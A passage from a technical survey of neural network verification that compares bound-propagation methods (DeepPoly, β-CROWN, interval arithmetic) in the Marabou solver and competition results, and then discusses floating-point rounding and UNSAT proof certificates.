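Complete clipping is more precise than relaxed clipping, but it is not always faster. In experiments that split the input region and used the output condition as the constraint, it needed fewer subproblems on all three benchmark sets. On nn4sys, a set of networks for computer systems, it reduced the number of subproblems from 2.7 million to 2.1 million but increased the running time from 1,194 to 2,846 seconds. On lsnc, a set of control networks, it reduced the number of subproblems from 92 million to 5 million and the running time from 99 to 84 seconds.

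### One linear program or many cheap passes

The β-CROWN paper compares the two approaches on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. BaBSR solves a linear program in each branch. β-CROWN used the same splitting heuristic and ran on a graphics processor.

| Network | BaBSR: seconds | Branches | Timeouts | β-CROWN: seconds | Branches | Timeouts |
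|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| Wide | 2,871 | 813 | 49% | 118 | 217,691 | 3% |
| Deep | 2,751 | 401 | 39% | 6 | 205 | 0% |

Dividing average time by average branches for the Base network gives about 2.3 seconds per branch for BaBSR and less than half a millisecond for β-CROWN. To make up for this difference, the linear program would have to remove thousands of branches for each branch it solves. The BaBSR times come from its own authors, so part of the gap may be due to different machines.

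The multipliers account for only a modest part of the speed-up. When Wang and colleagues switched them off but still optimised the slopes, the average time rose from 118 to 164 seconds on the Base network, from 78 to 149 on Wide and from 5.7 to 8.6 on Deep. These runs used a better splitting heuristic than those in the table. Most of the advantage over linear programming must therefore come from bounds that are quick to compute and from parallel hardware.

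Solving a linear program without splits is an even poorer use of time. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small input changes, CROWN verified 21.5% of the images in half a second each. Linear programs built on CROWN's hidden-layer bounds took 941 seconds per image and verified no more images. β-CROWN with splits verified 46.5% in 32 seconds per image. A linear solver thus adds most after a split, when it has joint constraints to use.

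Specialised code can narrow the gap between the two approaches. *CLIP-and-Verify* compared its procedure for applying several constraints with Gurobi limited to ten simplex iterations. The procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 for Gurobi, and its bounds had nearly the same average error (0.00085 against 0.0007).

These figures do not apply directly to Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors and uses its linear solver for more than computing bounds. DeepSoI needs it to find assignments that satisfy all linear constraints of the search state, including the inequalities from splits. β-CROWN also tests candidate inputs, but it takes the input that minimises its linear expression. This input is usually a corner of the box and may lie outside the branch.

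A solver like Marabou could still add the multipliers to its back-substitution and keep the linear solver for the states that remain open. Wu and colleagues do not describe such multipliers in Marabou 2.0. The multipliers do not require a graphics processor. On a single processor core, β-CROWN with the better splitting heuristic averaged 249 seconds on the Base network, compared with BaBSR's 2,368. In an SMT-based verifier, the multipliers would help most with hidden neurons such as q, whose phase follows from a split that back-substitution alone cannot use.

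## Measured effects on Marabou's speed and success

Network-level bounds speed Marabou up only if they save more search time than they take to compute. ReluVal and Neurify were faster than Reluplex, but those tests compared whole tools, so they do not isolate the effect of the bounds. The results for MiniMIP and Luna concern bounds computed without a case-splitting search. Some published experiments use Marabou itself, but none changes only the bounds in its search.

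### Three bound analyses in one tool

The most direct comparison is in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022), which tested interval arithmetic, Marabou's symbolic bound propagation and DeepPoly inside the same tool, CEGARETTE. The test set was 20 robustness properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, or 900 queries. Each query had two hours and one processor core.

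| Bound analysis | Finished | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 397 | 463 |
| Symbolic bound propagation | 851 | 49 |
| DeepPoly | 833 | 67 |

(The row for interval arithmetic adds up to only 860.) Cohen and colleagues describe DeepPoly as the most precise of the three methods and the slowest to compute. They say symbolic bounds did slightly better because they are faster to compute, and they used symbolic bounds in the rest of their experiments.

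The bounds served a different purpose here than in Marabou's search. CEGARETTE merges neurons to obtain a smaller, abstract network whose output is never lower than the original's. Marabou then checks whether the abstract network's output can exceed a threshold c. If Marabou returns UNSAT, the original network's output cannot exceed c either. If it returns a counterexample that fails on the original network, CEGARETTE splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

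Merging can raise the output so much that every abstract query has a false counterexample. CEGARETTE therefore computes a lower bound l′ on the abstract output and an upper bound u on the original output. If l′ is larger than u, it raises the threshold by l′ − u. This is sound because the abstract output exceeds the original by at least that much at every input.

In the paper's example, the original network computes 34x for x in [20, 21], so its output lies in [680, 714]. The abstract network computes 70x, which lies in [1400, 1470]. With the threshold c = 800, every input is a false counterexample. Raising the threshold by 1400 − 714 = 686 gives 1486, which the abstract network cannot reach.

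In this example, however, the bound u = 714 already proves that the original output stays below 800, so the abstract network is unnecessary. In general, if u > c, the new threshold c + l′ − u is still below l′, so every input satisfies the abstract query under either threshold. The higher threshold can therefore turn a SAT answer into UNSAT only if u ≤ c. In that case u alone proves the original query UNSAT, and plain Marabou with the same bound would close it before its first case split.

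The results thus depend largely on how often each analysis can prove a property without search. The interval arithmetic result fits this reading. CEGAR-NN, the older tool that CEGARETTE extends, never changes the threshold and also finished 397 of the ACAS Xu queries, so the interval bounds were probably too loose to make a difference.

The gap between symbolic bounds and DeepPoly is only 18 queries, or 2% of the total. Cohen and colleagues do not report how long each analysis took or how wide its bounds were, so the explanation based on speed remains untested. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since they note that small changes to a query can greatly change an SMT solver's search path. Their example is an MNIST network with 15 hidden layers, on which CEGARETTE with symbolic bounds finished fewer queries than CEGAR-NN (529 against 595), although it finished far more on the other networks.

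The comparison is good evidence that linear bounds are much more useful than plain intervals on ACAS Xu, but weak evidence that the symbolic method is better than DeepPoly for Marabou's own search. In that search, the solver also uses the bounds on hidden neurons and may recompute them thousands of times.

### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version that already had symbolic bound propagation. They collected 745 queries from four applications:

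- infinite loops in a robot's navigation
- the effect of haze on a classifier of traffic signs
- activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks
- explanations of an MNIST classifier's decisions

Each version had one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of processor time per query. Marabou 2.0 ran without external solvers, so neither version could benefit from Gurobi's speed.

Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

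The improvement cannot be attributed to DeepPoly alone, because the search procedure, the preprocessor and the simplex engine also changed. A query that spends nearly all its time in the simplex engine would run about twice as fast with the new engine, even with the old bounds. Much of the drop in memory use probably comes from no longer saving the whole simplex table at each split.

The early version of Marabou also computed bounds from the network's layers, so even a perfectly controlled comparison of the two versions would measure only the effect of moving from symbolic bounds to DeepPoly, not the overall benefit of network-level bounds.

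Tighter bounds should help most with UNSAT queries, because the solver has to close every branch, whereas on a SAT query it can find a counterexample early by luck. On the robot navigation queries, the gains were more consistent for UNSAT. For one of the robot's controllers, the early version ran for the full hour on five queries without an answer, and Marabou 2.0 proved all five UNSAT in 6 to 14 minutes each. The times for SAT queries moved in both directions. One fell from 1,763 seconds to 0.5, while two others rose from 0.2 seconds or less to 10.5 and 25.5 seconds. A faster simplex engine would also shorten UNSAT proofs, however, so this pattern suggests but does not prove that tighter bounds caused the gains.

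### Marabou in the verification competition

VNN-COMP compares complete tools on machines of equal cost. In 2023, Marabou came second overall and first among the tools that ran without a GPU. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances (721), followed by Marabou (594) and NeuralSAT (452). Wu and colleagues acknowledge a considerable gap between Marabou and tools that use GPUs, especially on larger networks, and plan to add GPU support to the network-level reasoner.

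Marabou initially placed third in the regular track in 2024, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). The track had twelve benchmark sets, each worth 100 points to the best tool. α,β-CROWN scored 1,200, PyRAT 1,000.8 and Marabou 751. The organisers later corrected a formatting problem that had cost NeuralSAT all its points, which moved NeuralSAT up to second place with 1,113.1 and Marabou down to fourth. PyRAT had used the same type of machine as Marabou, without a graphics processor, so Marabou was no longer the best tool on that hardware.

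The developers entered the same version of Marabou as in 2023, so its lower rank reflects different competitors and benchmarks.

Marabou also received no points for safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers. It solved 675 of the 1,080 instances, but the scoring program counted another 402 results as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Each of those results lost Marabou 150 points, while each correct answer earned 10. Marabou would have finished behind PyRAT even with full marks on this set.

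The results for single benchmark sets show where Marabou fell behind. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on seven of the twelve sets.

| Benchmark set | Instances | Proofs, Marabou | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, Marabou | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 134 | 139 | 45 | 47 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 60 | 59 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| CORA (images) | 180 | 22 | 24 | 134 | 134 |
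| Metaroom (convolutional networks) | 100 | 46 | 91 | 7 | 7 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 24 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 200 | 0 | 117 | 30 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 200 | 0 | 131 | 43 | 43 |

Marabou found almost as many counterexamples as the winner on all of these sets. It also proved nearly as many properties on the first three, but none on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

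These zeros partly result from how the proposers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify, and they filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. CROWN's bounds are nearly the same as DeepPoly's, so Marabou's default analysis had little chance of proving any of the remaining properties without case splits. Marabou did not complete any proofs with splits within the limit of 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN used optimised slopes, multipliers for splits and a graphics processor, and the competition results do not show which of these mattered most.

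Brix and colleagues observe that the best tools appear to be converging on linear bound propagation with branching, run on GPUs. Marabou uses the same kind of bounds but runs on CPUs and relies more on its linear solver, so its lower rank does not count against back-substitution itself.

The competition has produced no new measurement of Marabou since 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, again with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second, and Marabou is not among them. It could still have been entered, because eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew during the evaluation. Marabou is also missing from the 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

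One 2026 entry, SuperSimple, shows how well a verifier can score using bounds without splitting cases. It is a deliberately minimal baseline that looks for counterexamples by gradient descent, then tries CROWN, followed by α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these steps fail. It came ninth, the best result for a tool without a graphics processor, and finished ahead of nnenum, which can split cases. SuperSimple may have finished ahead partly because the final score is a sum over the benchmark sets, and it entered all of them while nnenum entered only twelve.

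### A test that would isolate the bounds

None of these studies runs Marabou with DeepPoly switched off and everything else unchanged. The closest tests used other solvers. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic bounds improved Reluplex, and complete clipping slightly increased the number of properties β-CROWN verified. Neither result shows how much DeepPoly contributes to Marabou, whose linear solver and row-by-row propagation may already make some of the same deductions.

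A suitable experiment would use one build of Marabou and run every query in four settings:

1. no network-level analysis, so that only the solver's own propagation tightens bounds
2. symbolic bound propagation at every search state
3. DeepPoly once, before the first split
4. DeepPoly at every search state, as in the default mode

The difference between settings 1 and 4 would give the total effect of DeepPoly. Setting 3 would show how much of that effect comes from recomputing the bounds after splits. Setting 2 would show whether the faster method that did best in CEGARETTE also does best in Marabou's search.

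The preprocessor, the linear solver, DeepSoI's budget and the time limit would have to stay the same across all runs. DeepSoI makes random choices, so each query would need several runs with different random seeds. The bounds also influence which ReLU the solver splits on, so a second set of runs with a fixed split order would separate this indirect effect from the direct effect of closing branches earlier.

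A test set that excludes every query CROWN can prove alone, as the CIFAR-100 set did, omits the cases in which DeepPoly makes search unnecessary. A test set should include both small and large networks, because the work of back-substitution grows with the square of the number of layers. UNSAT and SAT queries need separate results, since the robot navigation queries suggest that bound tightening affects them differently.

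Running time alone would not explain the outcome. Suppose the solver spends a time t at each search state without DeepPoly, and the analysis adds a time d. If the solver visits n states without DeepPoly and m states with it, DeepPoly saves time when

m · (t + d) < n · t.

If the analysis takes as long as everything else at a state (d = t), it has to cut the number of states by more than half to reduce the total running time. The experiment should therefore record the number of search states and the time spent in each component.

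It should also count the calls to the linear solver, because DeepPoly can reduce t itself. On the small network, suppose the solver does not use the backward deductions from y ≥ 4.2 and splits on the fourth ReLU first. It then visits three search states with or without DeepPoly. DeepPoly gives y ≤ 4 in the active branch and y ≤ 3 in the inactive branch, which closes both immediately. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 6 and y ≤ 4, so the inactive branch closes but the active branch needs a call to the linear solver. A count of search states would not show that DeepPoly saved one linear program.

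## Rounding errors and proof certificates

The soundness proof for DeepPoly's bounds assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Rounding can therefore turn a sound bound into a false one. A verifier can guard against this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It can also output a proof of its verdict for a separate program to check, as Marabou does in an optional mode.

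### How rounding produces a false bound

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so a program that adds 0.00000005 to 1 gets 1 again. If it does this a thousand times, the result is still 1, although the exact sum is 1.00005.

Suppose a verifier computes the upper bound of a pre-activation this way and then subtracts 1.00002. It gets −0.00002, so it fixes the ReLU as inactive and treats the neuron's output as 0. The exact bound is 0.00003, so the ReLU may be active for some inputs, and a large weight in the next layer can magnify the error. If the query is whether this neuron's output can be positive, the verifier immediately returns UNSAT, which may be wrong.

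Back-substitution is prone to such rounding errors because it sums many products of very different sizes. The small network avoids them because DeepPoly's coefficients at the root, such as 0.75 and 0.25, are sums of a few powers of two, which a computer stores exactly. Trained weights rarely produce such coefficients.

### Outward rounding

ReluVal and Neurify round outward, meaning they round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a neuron whose range is [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. With a precision of 0.0000001, the range becomes [0, 0]. If the next weight is 1,000, the result should be [0.00001, 0.00002], but it stays at [0, 0]. A 32-bit floating-point number can store values this small, but the program loses them when it adds them to a much larger number.

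With outward rounding, each of the thousand additions moves the upper bound to the next number the computer can store. The sum comes to about 1.00012, and the pre-activation's upper bound is about 0.0001. This bound is looser than the exact 0.00003 but sound, so the verifier does not fix the ReLU as inactive. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues report that 32-bit arithmetic with outward rounding was precise enough for all the properties they checked.

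Symbolic bounds are harder to round safely than numbers because rounding a coefficient up raises an upper bound only where the variable is positive. If a program rounds x/3 up to 0.334·x, the new expression is lower than the old one at x = −1. A safe method multiplies the coefficient's error by the largest absolute value of x and adds the result to the constant. Wang and colleagues write that ReluVal also rounds symbolic intervals outward, but they do not explain how it treats the coefficients.

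Luna's guarantee is weaker. LeCates and Wu state that its bounds are sound "modulo floating-point rounding", and they describe the leading existing tools the same way.

### False results from Reluplex

Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex reported counterexamples to property 2 of ACAS Xu for two networks that have none. They left these networks out of the comparison in the ReluVal paper, and in the Neurify paper they attributed the false counterexamples to a rounding bug that also ended the runs early.

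A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it. A false UNSAT verdict is more dangerous because it comes with no input to test. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that earlier work showed attackers can exploit such flaws.

In its ordinary mode, Marabou probably also computes bounds that are sound only up to rounding. Wu and colleagues do not mention outward rounding when they describe its network-level reasoner or simplex engine, and LeCates and Wu's remark about leading tools suggests the same.

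### Marabou's UNSAT certificates

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced proof certificates for Marabou's UNSAT verdicts. Each certificate is a proof tree with the same shape as the search tree. The checker confirms that the splits cover all cases and that no leaf has a solution.

For each leaf, the certificate contains a vector with one weight per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results. All the equations have the form "… = 0", so the sum must also be zero. If the variables' bounds force it to be negative, the leaf has no solution. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a vector exists for every leaf whose linear constraints contradict each other.

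On the small network, one split on the fourth ReLU is enough to refute y ≥ 4.2, even with bounds from interval arithmetic. In the active branch, where s4 = 0, the weights are:

| Equation | Weight |
|---|---|
| b1 + b2 − a3 = 0 | 1 |
| b1 − b2 − a4 = 0 | 1 |
| b3 + b4 − y = 0 | 1 |
| b3 − a3 − s3 = 0 | −1 |
| b4 − a4 − s4 = 0 | −1 |

The sum is 2·b1 + s3 + s4 − y = 0. Since b1 is at most 2, s3 and s4 are at most 0, and y is at least 4.2, the left side cannot exceed −0.2. In the inactive branch, b4 = 0 and the third equation is enough, because b3 + b4 − y ≤ 4 + 0 − 4.2 = −0.2.

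The bound s3 ≤ 0 holds because the third ReLU is always active; the equations alone do not imply it. The certificate records such a step as a lemma containing the starting bound (a3 ≥ 0), the derived bound (s3 ≤ 0) and, where necessary, a weight vector that proves the starting bound.

Marabou builds the vectors while it searches. For each derived bound, it stores a vector of weights that traces the bound back to the original equations. When the solver uses a row to tighten a bound, it combines the weights of the bounds involved and adds those of the row. If a variable's upper bound falls below its lower bound, the difference between the two bounds' vectors proves the contradiction.

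Rounding errors in the weights are usually harmless. If the first weight in the table were 1.001 instead of 1, the sum would contain the extra term 0.001·(b1 + b2 − a3). This term is at most 0.004, so the total would still be no higher than −0.196. However, the checker must add up the terms without rounding errors.

In the 2022 test, Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Of the 1.46 million leaves, 99.99% had a correct proof. A slower, trusted SMT solver confirmed that the remaining leaves had no solution, so all 113 UNSAT verdicts were right. In a later test on the same networks, Isac and colleagues again found one query whose proof sometimes failed the check, and they suspect numerical instability.

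### Whether proof mode covers DeepPoly

Neither test provides much evidence about rounding in DeepPoly's bounds, because proof mode does not appear to support them. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proof mode worked with only some of Marabou's features and not yet, for example, with parallel solving. Elboher, Isac and colleagues wrote in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (June 2025) that verifiers switch off unsupported optimisations whenever they produce proofs, and that no proof-producing verifier supported abstraction.

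Later that year, Isac and colleagues still listed abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes DeepPoly, as future work. They called it harder to support because the proof must also justify the linear relaxation of each ReLU. Marabou users therefore had to choose between DeepPoly's bounds and a certificate at that point.

A newer verifier built on Marabou writes its proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers, which several existing checkers can read. This reduces dependence on Marabou's own checker, but DeepPoly's bounds would still need their own proof steps.

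### A certificate for y ≤ 4.5

In principle, such steps are straightforward, because every DeepPoly bound is a weighted sum of simpler inequalities. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, calls the weights an entailment certificate. They must not be negative, and the weighted sum must give the claimed inequality or a stronger one. For DeepPoly's bound y ≤ 4.5 on the small network, they are:

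| Inequality | Weight | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| b4 ≤ a4/2 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b1 ≤ a1/2 + 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b2 ≤ a2/2 + 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the checker substitutes the network's equations and b3 = a3, all the hidden neurons and inputs cancel, leaving y ≤ 4.5. The certificate's weights are the variables' coefficients during back-substitution, so DeepPoly already computes the certificate and would only have to save it.

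The checker also needs a reason to accept each ReLU's upper line. The line for b4 is valid only if a4 lies in [−2, 2]. Given that range, the checker can verify the line by looking at the two phases:

- **Active.** Here b4 = a4, so the line requires a4 ≤ a4/2 + 1. This is a4 ≤ 2 with weight 0.5.
- **Inactive.** Here b4 = 0, so the line requires 0 ≤ a4/2 + 1. This is a4 ≥ −2 with weight 0.5.

For general bounds l and u, the two weights are −l/(u − l) and u/(u − l).

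The range of a4 needs a certificate too. The bound a4 ≤ 2 follows from b1's upper line and b2 ≥ 0, each with weight 1, and from x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, each with weight 0.5. The upper lines of b1 and b2 depend on the ranges of a1 and a2, which follow from the input box. The equation b3 = a3 requires a3 ≥ 0, which follows from adding b1 ≥ 0 and b2 ≥ 0. The full certificate consists of eight weighted sums: two each for a1, a2 and a4, and one each for a3 and y.

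Such certificates grow quickly with depth. In an ACAS Xu network, a bound in the sixth hidden layer can depend on the lines of 250 earlier ReLUs. Certifying both bounds of all 300 pre-activations could require up to 75,000 weights for ReLU lines alone. A solver that recomputes its bounds after every split would have to add new weights at each search state.

### Smaller proofs

Marabou's certificates can grow too large even without DeepPoly. In the 2025 experiments, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory with a 16 GB limit. Isac and colleagues therefore remove lemmas that a proof does not need. Each time the solver closes a leaf, their program traces which lemmas the leaf's weighted sum uses and which earlier lemmas those depend on. Once the solver finishes part of the tree, the program can delete the unused lemmas there.

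It also drops lemmas that are not needed for the contradiction. Suppose the query on the small network were y ≥ 7, and the solver had derived b3 ≤ 3. Then b3 + b4 − y would be at most 3 + 2 − 7 = −2. With the original bound b3 ≤ 4, it would be at most 4 + 2 − 7 = −1, which is still negative, so the proof does not need the lemma.

The table compares the original proofs with those after both steps, averaged over the queries that every version solved. Size is the number of weight vectors.

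| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking time | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s | +11% |
| CORA (images) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | +24% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | +2% |

Tracing dependencies accounted for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, it alone eliminated all 57 memory failures and raised the number of proved UNSAT queries from 82 to 107. Isac and colleagues expect the same approach to help with proofs of linear relaxations, once Marabou supports such proofs. The approach would suit DeepPoly well, since many of the bounds DeepPoly computes at a search state may not be needed to close the branch.

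A solver can also derive conflicts from certificates and reuse those conflicts elsewhere in the search tree. In the solver design mentioned earlier, Gokavarapu attaches the assumed phases to each certificate of infeasibility, and those phases form a conflict.

### Checking the checker

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they formally proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. On average, it took 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou's original solving and checking.

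According to Isac and colleagues, the Imandra checker could not yet check the proofs of lemmas. On the small network, a proof can avoid the lemma s3 ≤ 0 by also splitting on the third ReLU in the active branch of the fourth. If the third is inactive, b3 = 0 and y = b4 ≤ 2, which contradicts the query. In larger networks, replacing every lemma with a split could make the proof tree much larger. For DeepPoly, the checker would need to support lemmas and have a rule for the upper and lower lines of unstable ReLUs.

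Desmartin and colleagues define a query to include the hidden neurons' ranges, which are computed by interval arithmetic. The certificate does not prove these ranges, so a rounding error in them could produce a valid certificate for the wrong query. To rule this out, the checker would have to recompute the ranges from the input box in exact arithmetic.

Rounding also affects the network itself. Isac and colleagues note that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical network, whereas the deployed one runs in floating point. An exact proof that y stays below 4.2 therefore may not hold when the network runs on a particular chip or software library. A margin such as the small network's 0.2 helps only if the deployed network's rounding errors are smaller.

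### Proofs for simplified networks

Elboher and colleagues propose a way to certify another kind of abstraction, in which the verifier replaces the network with a smaller one. The certificate has two independent parts. One is an ordinary Marabou proof that the smaller network satisfies the property. The other is a proof that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original, so the original satisfies the property too.

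CORA, a tool that merges neurons with similar ranges, builds the smaller network. In one example, three hidden neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA removes all three and adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output instead. The checker can confirm this step by multiplying the ranges by the weights. Marabou can represent the interval as an extra input with those bounds, so its existing proof mode applies to the smaller network.

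The verifier can first solve the smaller network without producing a proof, then generate one only if the result is UNSAT. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be shorter because the network has fewer neurons, but they had not yet implemented or tested the method. The method does not certify DeepPoly, because its second part relies on interval arithmetic. For analyses with linear relaxations, Elboher and colleagues point to a separate programming language in which developers can define an analysis and prove it sound. Such a proof would cover DeepPoly's rules for all networks, but a verifier would still have to account for rounding each time it applied them.
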